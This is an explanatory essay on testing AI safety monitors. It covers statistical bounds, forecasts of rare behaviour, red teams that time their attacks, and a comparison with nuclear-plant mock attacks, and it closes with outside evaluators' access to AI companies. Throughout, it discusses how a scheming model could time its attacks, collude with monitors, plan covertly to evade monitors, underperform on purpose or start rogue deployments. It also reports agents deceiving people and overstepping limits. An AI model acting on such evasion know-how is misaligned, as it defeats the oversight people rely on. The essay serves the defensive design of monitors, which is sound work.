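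Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it, and it also works for subgroups, such as a single age group. For AI monitoring, the important subgroup is the kind of action that the trusted monitor judges badly. If only 50 of the 1,000 tests involve such actions, the bound for them is 6%.

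The rule also assumes the tester would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. If a tester relies on a monitor that recognises 2% of failures, 1,000 clean tests count as only 20, and the bound rises to 15%.

### What random review can find

Once the model is in use, people can review a random share of its actions, up to the audit budget. If they review 1%, they have a 1% chance of seeing a given harmful act. The chance that they see at least one of k harmful acts is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which reaches 90% only when k is 230.

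| Review | Acts for a 50% chance of seeing one | Acts for a 90% chance | Most acts that a clean record allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of actions | 69 | 230 | About 300 |
| 0.5% of actions | 139 | 460 | About 600 |
| 0.5%, and reviewers recognise half the harm | 277 | 920 | About 1,200 |

The last column uses the same 95% standard as the 3/n rule, and its figures don't depend on how long the reviews have gone on. A developer who has reviewed 1% of actions and found nothing can conclude that there were at most about 300 harmful acts in the period reviewed, whether that was a week or a year. A longer clean record lowers the limit on the share of actions that could be harmful, but not the limit on their number. Random checks may deter a model that tries to avoid detection, but this limit offers little reassurance if a single act could be disastrous.

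Random review has one advantage over tests before release. It samples real use, so a model can't behave better for the reviewers unless it can predict which actions they will read.

### Forecasting from near misses

A tester can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, turned this into a forecast. Their method has four steps:

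1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The tester can put the same query to the model many times or, for one fixed answer, calculate the probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above it.
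4. Extend the line to queries too rare to appear in the test.

In symbols, the line and the forecast of the highest score among n queries are:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

highest score among n queries ≈ −(ln n + b) ÷ a

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which gives a straight line, and they support this assumption with an informal argument rather than a proof.

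Here is an invented example with 1,000 test queries:

| How rare the query is | Chance that it produces a failure | Score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 3 | −0.14 | Forecast |

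Each row adds 0.69 to the score, which halves the number of zeros in the odds. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failure, but the line predicts that the worst query in a million would produce a failure about a third of the time. The risk over all queries adds up to about six failures in a million, far fewer than the 3,000 that the 3/n rule allows. The forecast is much more precise because it assumes that the line continues, and the 3/n rule makes no such assumption.

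### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them on sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest forecasts covered almost 1,000 times as many queries as the test. They first studied requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

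Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the estimates were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. Most of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even a large factor usually meant a small absolute difference. The method underestimated 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, underestimated 72% of the time.

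Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error in the forecast of the highest probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the simpler method. These choices are closer to the behaviour that monitors are meant to catch, but the model was only answering multiple-choice questions, and they caution that its answers might not reflect what it would do in a more open setting.

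Repeating every query thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so most of the forecasts about dangerous information used the probability of one fixed answer as a stand-in. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, removed much of the need for this shortcut by estimating the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition takes. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Their method needs access to the model's internals, and it relies on an AI judge to recognise harm, so it misses any harm that the judge misses.

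### When tests and deployment differ

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. This works if the pattern continues past the last measurement, which Jones and colleagues assume it does. In their experiments, the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and only the number of queries changes.

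Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast can fail badly even on ordinary data. Using real user prompts marked as toxic, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

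One possible cause is a rare kind of input that the test happens to miss. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which 0.32% of prompts were especially effective at getting a model to reveal a password. A test set of 44 prompts will usually contain none of these, while a deployment set of 891 will almost always contain at least one. The line then describes only the common prompts. Checking that the test data look much like real use is not enough, because Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ without limit in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough.

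OpenAI has tried to make the test resemble deployment as closely as possible. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's.

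The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting "calculator hacking", a way of earning a good score in training without doing the task as intended. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. The main cause was probably that the test didn't reproduce the model's working environment, including its tools, closely enough. The change in users' requests between releases mattered less. If a difference between the test and real use can hide most cases of a fault the model isn't trying to conceal, it could hide a deliberate act completely.

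### A model that chooses its moment

A model that did harm at random, with the same low probability in every task, would satisfy the same-distribution assumption. The 3/n bound would then be valid, though perhaps too loose to be useful. The assumption fails when the model's behaviour depends on something that differs between the test and real use, such as whether it has a working administrator password or believes it is in a test.

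Such a model may have exactly zero probability of doing harm in the test, however often the tester repeats the query. The ten highest scores then come from honest failures, and the line forecasts more of them. In the invented example, the forecast of six failures in a million could be accurate and still leave out the one time the model receives the password and uses it to steal data.

A better formula can't correct this, because the test scores contain no information about what the model will do in the other situation. Schwarzer and Niekum accept the same limit for rare inputs and propose changing the model instead. They trained models so that the forecast from a small test would be accurate, which cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. But they warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. Also,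 none of their models had a reason to mislead the forecaster.

Realistic tests help somewhat more. Williams and colleagues found that models given replayed real conversations showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in actual use, and much less often than in traditional tests. A model that waits until it thinks nobody is testing it might therefore act during a replay, but one that waits for a particular opportunity will not, unless the old conversations contain that opportunity.

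### Letting the red team choose when to attack

The rate of harm in a test is a poor measure of the danger, because the model can choose how often to act. A developer can instead have a red team supply the harmful acts and measure how many the monitors catch. The red team receives a long series of tasks and chooses when to attack, and it may let thousands of tasks pass first. The score is the chance that the monitors catch an attack when one happens, not the share of all tasks that go well. If a red team attacks once in 10,000 tasks and succeeds, 99.99% of the tasks were harmless, but the monitors missed the only attack.

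Having a red team produce the attacks also reduces the number of tests needed. If the monitors catch all of 100 similar attacks, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3% on the share of such attacks that get through. A developer who waited for the model to attack unprompted might need to run millions of tasks to see one attack. But the bound covers only attacks like those the red team tried.

The timing of attacks can change the measured catch rate considerably. Suppose that the monitors flag 40% of one kind of attack, and that reviewers read one flag in five in a quiet week but one in 20 in a busy week. The reviewers then catch 8% of these attacks in quiet weeks and 2% in busy ones. Testers who spread their attacks evenly across equal numbers of quiet and busy weeks would report a catch rate of 5%, while a red team free to wait for busy weeks would report 2%.

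The score also has to take account of how much harm each attack does. In this example, the units of harm are arbitrary:

| Attack | Harm if it succeeds | Chance of catching it | Expected harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking a minor document | 1 | 40% | 0.6 |
| Weakening a security check | 20 | 78% | 4.4 |
| Stealing the model itself | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |

The theft is by far the most dangerous attack, but the monitors catch it most reliably, so a developer who looked only at the catch rates would work on the leaks first. Any weights given for danger are partly guesswork, so a developer should publish the catch rates beside them. A catch should also count only if it comes in time to prevent the harm, since a review half an hour after a theft can't bring back the data.

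### Models with poor timing

It's fair to object that such a test overstates the danger from a model that can't time its actions well. Suppose that a monitor stops working for one hour each month. A red team that knows the hour will get every attack past it. A model that can't detect the failure and acts at a random time will hit that hour about once in 720 attempts. A developer who relied on the red team's score alone might reject a system that would stop nearly every attack this model could make. Jones and colleagues raise a similar objection to deliberate searches for failures, which can find cases too rare ever to come up in practice. (They add that such searches can also miss failures, by looking in the wrong place.)

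*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some leading models from 2025 could act at a very low chosen rate under some conditions but were unreliable under others. However, a model may not need to control its rate. It could instead do nothing until it recognises a good opportunity, such as a password that works. This is probably easier, and the objection is much weaker for a model that can do it.

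A developer can measure how much timing matters by running the same attacks at random moments and at moments the red team has chosen. If the monitors catch 5% of the randomly timed attacks and 2% of those timed by the red team, the objection hardly affects the decision. If they catch 99% and 0%, as they might with the monthly failure, nearly all the protection depends on the model timing its attacks badly, and the developer would do better to repair the monitor than to argue about the model's abilities.

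Letting the monitored model choose the moments itself would give a more direct measure, but a scheming model could choose badly on purpose. Choosing well is therefore stronger evidence of the model's ability than choosing badly is of a lack of it. The developer would also have to repeat the test after every upgrade, because a new model may time its actions better than the last.

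## Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

Testers of AI monitors have little experience deciding what a red team may know and when it may attack. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial nuclear plants, has made such decisions for decades. In 1979 it added to its regulations a description of the attacker that plants must be able to repel, and it has run mock attacks since 1991.

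### An attacker defined by law

That legally defined attacker is called the design basis threat. The text in force in July 2026, *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed. They may come in one group or several and use stealth or deception, and they know enough to identify the equipment they need to destroy. The text also covers vehicle bombs and cyber attacks.

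The NRC classifies the details of the threat that plants must defend against, including the number of attackers and their exact weapons. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, explains how the NRC limited that threat. A 1967 rule, still in effect at the time of the report, exempts plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", such as a foreign government. In 2003, the NRC raised the threat to the largest reasonable one "against which a regulated private guard force should be expected to defend". Its 2007 revision left out attacks by aircraft because the NRC considered them beyond the reasonable responsibility of a private force.

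### The insider

The attackers in the definition also have help from a knowledgeable insider. The help may be passive, such as giving them information, or active, such as letting them in, disabling alarms or joining the attack. The rules allow for one plant worker to help the mock attackers, according to *Nuclear inSecurity* (Lochbaum, 2014), a post for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists. Slides by an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission list an active insider among the features of the exercises.

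Plants have to screen their workers with checks that include drug tests and psychological assessments. But nothing in the definition lets a plant leave out the insider because its staff have passed. The NRC always assumes inside help, so nobody has to estimate how likely a particular plant is to employ a traitor.

A colluding monitor could give both kinds of help. If it recognises harm and doesn't report it, it has much the same effect as an insider who disables an alarm. If it tells the monitored model which actions the trusted monitor tends to miss, it helps passively. A developer who followed the NRC's approach would assume both happen and test what protection is left.

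The assumption weakens an AI developer's defence more, however. The Congressional Research Service reported an average of about 75 security staff per site, across several shifts, so one traitor leaves most of a plant's defence intact. An AI developer with two monitors loses the stronger one if it colludes, and every copy of it may collude at once.

The definition also lists "an internal threat" separately from the outside assault, so a plant must guard against a worker who acts without outside attackers. The nearest case in AI monitoring would be an untrusted monitor that itself does harm, for instance by falsifying records.

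### How an exercise runs

In a force-on-force exercise, a mock attacking force tries to reach a target set, a group of safety components, and pretends to destroy it. In a real attack, losing the whole set could damage the reactor's core or its spent fuel. The NRC's *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program*, which its staff wrote in early 2026, describes the steps of an NRC-led exercise:

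1. **Planning visit.** Inspectors spend a week at the plant. They tour the site, study its written defence strategy and work through possible attacks in table-top drills.
2. **Choice of scenarios.** The inspectors use what they have learned to design attacks and give these to the mock force, which writes a detailed plan. The inspectors approve the plan and pass it to the plant's organisers.
3. **Preparation.** The mock force rehearses for two weeks, or three from 2027. The plant arranges any simulations and can object to parts of a scenario that it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.
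4. **The exercises.** The mock force attacks during a second week on site. Both sides use blanks and lasers instead of bullets, and a separate guard force protects the plant in the meantime.
5. **Evaluation.** The inspectors assess the defence and the plant's own review of it, and check that the plant has recorded any weaknesses for correction.

The guards know that an attack will come within a period of several hours, but they don't know the scenario.

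Inspectors have traditionally rated an exercise effective if the guards protected the target set, and ineffective if the attackers "destroyed" or compromised every component in it. They rated it indeterminate if something had distorted the result, for example if the guards won using methods that weren't part of the plant's strategy or training. Such a win doesn't show whether the planned defence works, which is what the NRC wants to know. Testers of AI monitors could likewise rate a test indeterminate if the attack failed only because of an unrelated software fault.

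### Keeping the test honest

Since 2005, federal law has required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the exercises. The NRC uses an attacking force trained to its own standards of fitness, tactics and weapons skill. It keeps this force separate from the plant's guards, and members can't attack the plants where they work. The inspection teams include active-duty advisers from US special operations forces. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the advisers help design the scenarios and independently evaluate the attackers' performance. This evaluation is important because a weak attack can make a plant look strong. The NRC also controls the scenarios and supplies the laser equipment.

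Before September 2001, plants often used their own security officers as mock attackers, along with officers from other plants and members of police tactical teams. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* faults this practice for inconsistency. If one plant faced skilled attackers and another faced poor ones, comparing their results would mean little. Guards who attacked their own plant also had a conflict of interest, since they may not have wanted to embarrass their colleagues or employer.

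The newer arrangement only partly removed the industry from the attacking side. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's largest trade association, manages one of the two current mock forces, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. In 2004, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the industry for choosing the security company Wackenhut to manage the attackers. Wackenhut guarded many of the plants, and the Department of Energy had accused it of cheating in earlier exercises. Because the industry manages the mock forces, the test's independence depends heavily on how the NRC controls the scenarios and supervises those forces.

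### What the results show

In 2012, the NRC carried out 23 inspections at 22 power plants and one fuel facility. Eleven found performance deficiencies, nearly all of low significance. In one exercise, the attackers simulated destroying or damaging a complete target set.

The results for 2013 were similar. According to Lochbaum, the NRC planned about 69 exercises at 23 sites, of which two were cancelled and two were indeterminate. The attackers won one of the remaining 65. Lochbaum saw merit in reading the loss as evidence that plants were still vulnerable, but also in noting that the guards had won 64 times and that the losing plant could now correct its weakness.

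One loss in 65 is a rate of 1.5%, but by the 95% standard used earlier for clean tests, the true rate could be as high as about 7%. A single plant has far too few exercises to measure its reliability. A plant that won all three of its exercises could still lose up to 63% of similar attacks, and a plant that won its only exercise could lose up to 95%.

The exercises, like a red team's attacks on AI monitors, are more useful for finding weaknesses. NRC staff wrote in 2026 that mock attacks still reveal problems that are hard to see in security plans, even at plants that have been through several earlier inspections.

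### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". In July, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises.

NRC staff didn't go that far. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed two NRC-led exercises in a single visit. King, the agency's executive director for operations, argued that one exercise might end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners rejected the second exercise in early April 2026 and decided to phase out NRC-led exercises after the current three-year cycle (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

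| Period | NRC-led exercises per plant in three years | Plant-run exercises the NRC observes |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | 3 | 0 |
| 2014 to 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 2026 to 2028 | 1 | 1 |
| From 2029 | 0 | 1 |

The commissioners also accepted two of King's other proposals. Inspectors will stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, and a lost exercise will no longer count as a deficiency in itself. Previously, it led to a finding of very low safety significance, the mildest kind. Plants may write their own scenarios, but the NRC will choose the targets, the lines of attack and the attackers' characteristics, and must approve the finished scenarios.

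King also told the commissioners about two changes that didn't need their approval. One is a scoring method that the industry is developing to cap how many characteristics of the design basis threat an exercise can combine. The other ends live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and relies on other inspections to look for weaknesses to those tactics. King acknowledged that people might conclude the exercises no longer covered the full threat. He estimated that his whole package would cut security inspections from 287 hours a year per plant to between 149 and 170.

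Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, called the planned plant-run exercises a "stage-managed event" and compared them to professional wrestling. In the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), he argued that the exercises would create conflicts of interest that Congress had told the NRC to prevent. According to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, the NRC replied that it would provide independent oversight and that moving from pass or fail to training would greatly reduce concerns about conflicts of interest.

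The NRC's reply is partly right, because a plant has less reason to rig an exercise that nobody grades. But the plant still benefits from an easy attack, because it has to correct any weaknesses the exercise reveals, which can be expensive. The NRC staff also note in their background paper that observed plant-run exercises don't use the independent attackers, standard equipment or NRC-written scenarios that protect NRC-led ones. The commissioners have asked for a transition plan by June 2028 and told staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and mock forces.

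In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the plants' larger role, saying that they know their facilities better than the NRC does and that this will make the scenarios more realistic. Inside knowledge can produce a harder attack, but only if the people who have it want the attack to succeed. A developer of AI monitors also has inside knowledge and mixed motives. It can tell a red team everything it knows about the system and let the red team write the attacks.

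The requirements for plants may change too. In June 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security rules with performance goals. The NRC estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years and said plants would remain protected against credible threats. Lyman objected in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that owners could dismiss their armed response forces and rely on local police.

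### Advance notice

Critics had doubts about the exercises long before these changes. Lochbaum pointed out that the NRC told plants the date and time more than a month ahead, while real attackers would be unlikely to give any warning. The NRC says it must give notice to keep people safe and to let the plant organise two sets of guards, one for the exercise and one for real protection.

Those are good reasons, but an announced exercise probably shows the guards at their most alert. In 2007, someone filmed guards sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. A mock attack with a month's notice would be unlikely to reveal that problem. Advance notice also prevents the mock attackers from choosing a moment when the defence is weak, which is one of a real attacker's main advantages. A test of AI monitors doesn't need advance notice, since a red team can insert harmful actions into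 ordinary traffic without endangering anyone, provided the actions have no real effect.

### What the limit leaves untested

Critics also say that the NRC should set the design basis threat by what terrorists could do, not by what private guards can handle. In January 2009, NRC staff proposed giving the attackers additional capabilities, but the commissioners split 2–2 and the proposal failed. The NRC considers its exercises realistic and challenging, and leaves defense against air attacks to the military and other federal bodies. In its list of frequently asked questions, it responds to the objection that no exercise can fully prepare a plant by saying that training and exercises should prepare it for an attack equal to the design basis threat, which is a much narrower claim than being prepared for any attack.

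Limiting the attackers' strength makes the test clearer and cheaper. Any guard force would lose to a large enough army, so inspectors would learn nothing about the guards from an exercise with no limit. A limit tells owners what they have to pay for and lets inspectors compare plants that faced the same standard. If a plant loses, its owners have failed to meet a known duty and can't blame an impossible opponent.

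But a win doesn't show how much more the plant could have withstood. Owners also have little reason to pay for protection beyond the limit, so a slightly stronger attack might succeed. The NRC sets the limit partly by what guards can be expected to do, so its exercises are poorly suited to testing whether that is enough.

The same method would hide the weakest link in combined monitoring. Suppose the developer in the worked example defined the attacker by what its monitors could reasonably be expected to catch. The red team would then use only the actions that the trusted monitor judges well, and the pair would catch 78% of them even if the untrusted monitor colluded. The test would leave out the actions that the trusted monitor catches 2% of the time, even though a monitored model could choose them. If the developer instead limited the attacker to what the monitored model can do, the test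 would include those actions, and the developer could still exclude attacks that the model has no means of carrying out.

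## What outside testers of AI companies may see and do

A developer has to know what the monitored model can do before it can limit a red team to the same abilities. Outsiders often can't check those abilities, because companies may use their most capable models internally long before the public sees them. In early 2026, four companies let METR test such models and told METR how they monitored them.

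### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The report, which METR published in May 2026, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wanted to assess the risk of a rogue deployment, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence and the findings:

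| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harm could agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, companies' accounts of how they use agents | Agents finished some software projects that take experts days or weeks, but were clearly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
| Motive: might they try? | Recorded incidents, companies' own red-team tests, the incentives in training | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to seem to finish |
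| Opportunity: could they succeed? | Information about monitoring, tests of how far models depend on written reasoning | Monitors caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and an attacker could disable or fool them |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

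The evidence about motive is the hardest to interpret. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power, but a model that was good at scheming would leave no such case for METR to find. However, METR gave little weight to benchmarks of how models are inclined to behave, which a scheming model could pass by behaving well.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could redact or anonymise information about themselves. Any of them could also have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether other companies started the exercise and dropped out. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with the companies. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend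 and that mattered little to its assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, but one reader of its summary objected that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Should a red team have advantages that models lack?

A METR researcher with inside access at Anthropic found weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its AI agents. METR nevertheless judged that current models would find it very hard to do the same. The researcher's knowledge was a smaller part of the reason than their ability to plan in private, since a model writes its reasoning where monitors can read it. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes.

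There are two reasons to limit red teams to the abilities of current models. A developer has only so many engineers, and working on weaknesses that no model can exploit leaves them less time for weaknesses that a model could soon exploit. Also, if a red team is strong enough to defeat every system, its results won't help the developer choose between systems.

One argument against limiting the red team is that the limit relies on a guess about the model. METR had good evidence for its guess. According to the information it received, the architecture of each company's best model made long step-by-step reasoning impossible without a written chain of thought. A weak monitor can also recognise a plan written in plain words, so this protection might survive even if the untrusted monitor colluded. But a short plan may need little writing, and a model may write misleading reasoning.

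An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a red team gets 60% of its attacks past the monitors when it plans in private, and 3% when the monitors read its notes. Let r be the share of attacks that a model can plan without leaving a readable trace. Its success rate is then:

r × 60% + (1 − r) × 3%

The model succeeds 3% of the time if r is zero, 8.7% if r is 10%, and 31.5% if r is 50%. A developer who has both test results can revise the estimate as models change. A developer who tested only with readable notes has just the 3% figure and doesn't know how much higher the success rate could go.

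The value of r may already be rising. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's safety document by the blogger thezvi, reports OpenAI's finding that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

It makes sense to treat limits on a model's access differently from limits on its skill or knowledge. If a model has no password for a system, the developer can verify that and keep it that way. It is much harder to verify whether the model can plan silently or has worked out the fusion rule, and the answer may change with the next upgrade. A red team therefore loses little by leaving out attacks that require the missing password, but if it leaves out attacks that require more skill than the model has shown, it may have to start again in a few months.

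### How quickly a reassuring result expires

Anthropic published its Risk Report in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, dated October 20. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its own conclusions during the publication process. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote in summary that METR questioned the report's method but affirmed that the risk was low.

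The low risk may be due to the models' limits rather than to strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) partly supports this. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It then argues that they are unlikely to be badly misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. It considers severe misalignment that is pervasive and undetected "very unlikely". If a model did have it, Anthropic claims only that catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

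The company is more confident about misalignment that it knows of or that appears only in some contexts, and considers mitigation "likely" there. So its argument rests partly on safeguards as well as on the models' limits. But it relies least on safeguards when every copy of a model has the same hidden aims, which is the case that matters most for combined monitoring. METR's own conclusion in May rested more directly on limits, since it found that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust.

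Such a conclusion has to be renewed whenever the models improve. Anthropic lists among its limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an 11-week METR investigation found that, on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

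Suppose that a model was a year away from being able to defeat its monitors, at the old rate of progress. At 1.9 times that rate, the margin lasts 6.3 months, and across the confidence interval it lasts between 4.3 and 8 months. (This assumes that covert abilities improve in step with general ones, which nobody knows. They could lag behind or jump ahead.)

Publication takes up part of that time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 but assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15. A delay that long would use up nearly 60% of the margin in the example. Between those dates, Anthropic finished training two more internal models.

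METR agreed in that review that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It had been more critical of the same section in the February edition, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company had not adequately supported this claim. An outside reviewer can therefore publicly disagree with a company it depends on for access, though the company may still influence it in the softer way METR described in May.

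A result that depends on safeguards can also become outdated, because a more capable model may find a way around them. Random human review is less vulnerable to this, although such a model may also be better at making a harmful action look harmless.

### What the EU code requires

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets rules for some of these choices. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to specify the attackers that their security must withstand, and defines outside attackers by their number of people, time and money. This resembles the design basis threat for nuclear plants, except that the NRC keeps the number of attackers secret. The code also counts AI models, as well as people, as insider threats.

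Limits on people and time in a test suit human attackers better than AI ones. A thousand agents working for one day put in 24,000 hours, which would equal nearly 14 years of work by one person if an agent did as much in an hour as a person does. About 1,200 agents worked for days in the July incident. A company that tested its monitors against an AI insider with only the resources of a small human team could greatly underestimate how many ideas the insider would have time to try.

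Appendix 3 of the code covers how companies test their models. Much of it concerns elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Signatories must use up-to-date methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model, including the risk that it underperforms on purpose. They must also match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the tools the model will have when deployed. These rules matter when a red team's limits depend on the model's measured abilities. If those abilities are underestimated, the red team will be too weak and the monitors will look better than they are.

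The appendix also requires companies to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own. Exceptions include when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when a company has searched and found nobody qualified. Testers must have adequate access, information and time. What counts as adequate for a test of monitors is debatable, because testers can have access to a model without seeing the monitors' thresholds and the records of past flags. Companies and evaluators were negotiating similar questions in the autumn of 2026.

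### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, leading AI companies promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like" access to training, evaluation and deployment. Evaluators with this access are called embedded evaluators. Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitors cover all its uses and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. An outsider with only the model can't examine those. Apollo Research, which studies scheming in AI models, has an interest in the outcome because it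 has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the argument applies strongly to combined monitoring, where the result depends on thresholds, a fusion rule and reviewers, none of which come with a copy of the model.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR had begun to receive this access. The terms give METR more freedom than it had in the earlier work:

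| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Internal models, their raw reasoning, information on use and monitoring | No approval of the report, but companies could redact or leave silently |
| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of its report | Could veto or redact |
| Review of the automated research section, November | Internal version and extensive other data | Could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
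| Embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No veto, only narrow redactions that METR can publicly question |

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Other evaluators get less access. Those on the lowest of three tiers, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

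The restriction on architectural information could matter for tests of monitoring. In May, METR used such information to argue that models couldn't do long reasoning silently, which was central to its view that monitors would catch them. An embedded team without that information would have to take the company's word about silent reasoning. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason. Testing monitors that read a model's reasoning seems to be a strong reason.

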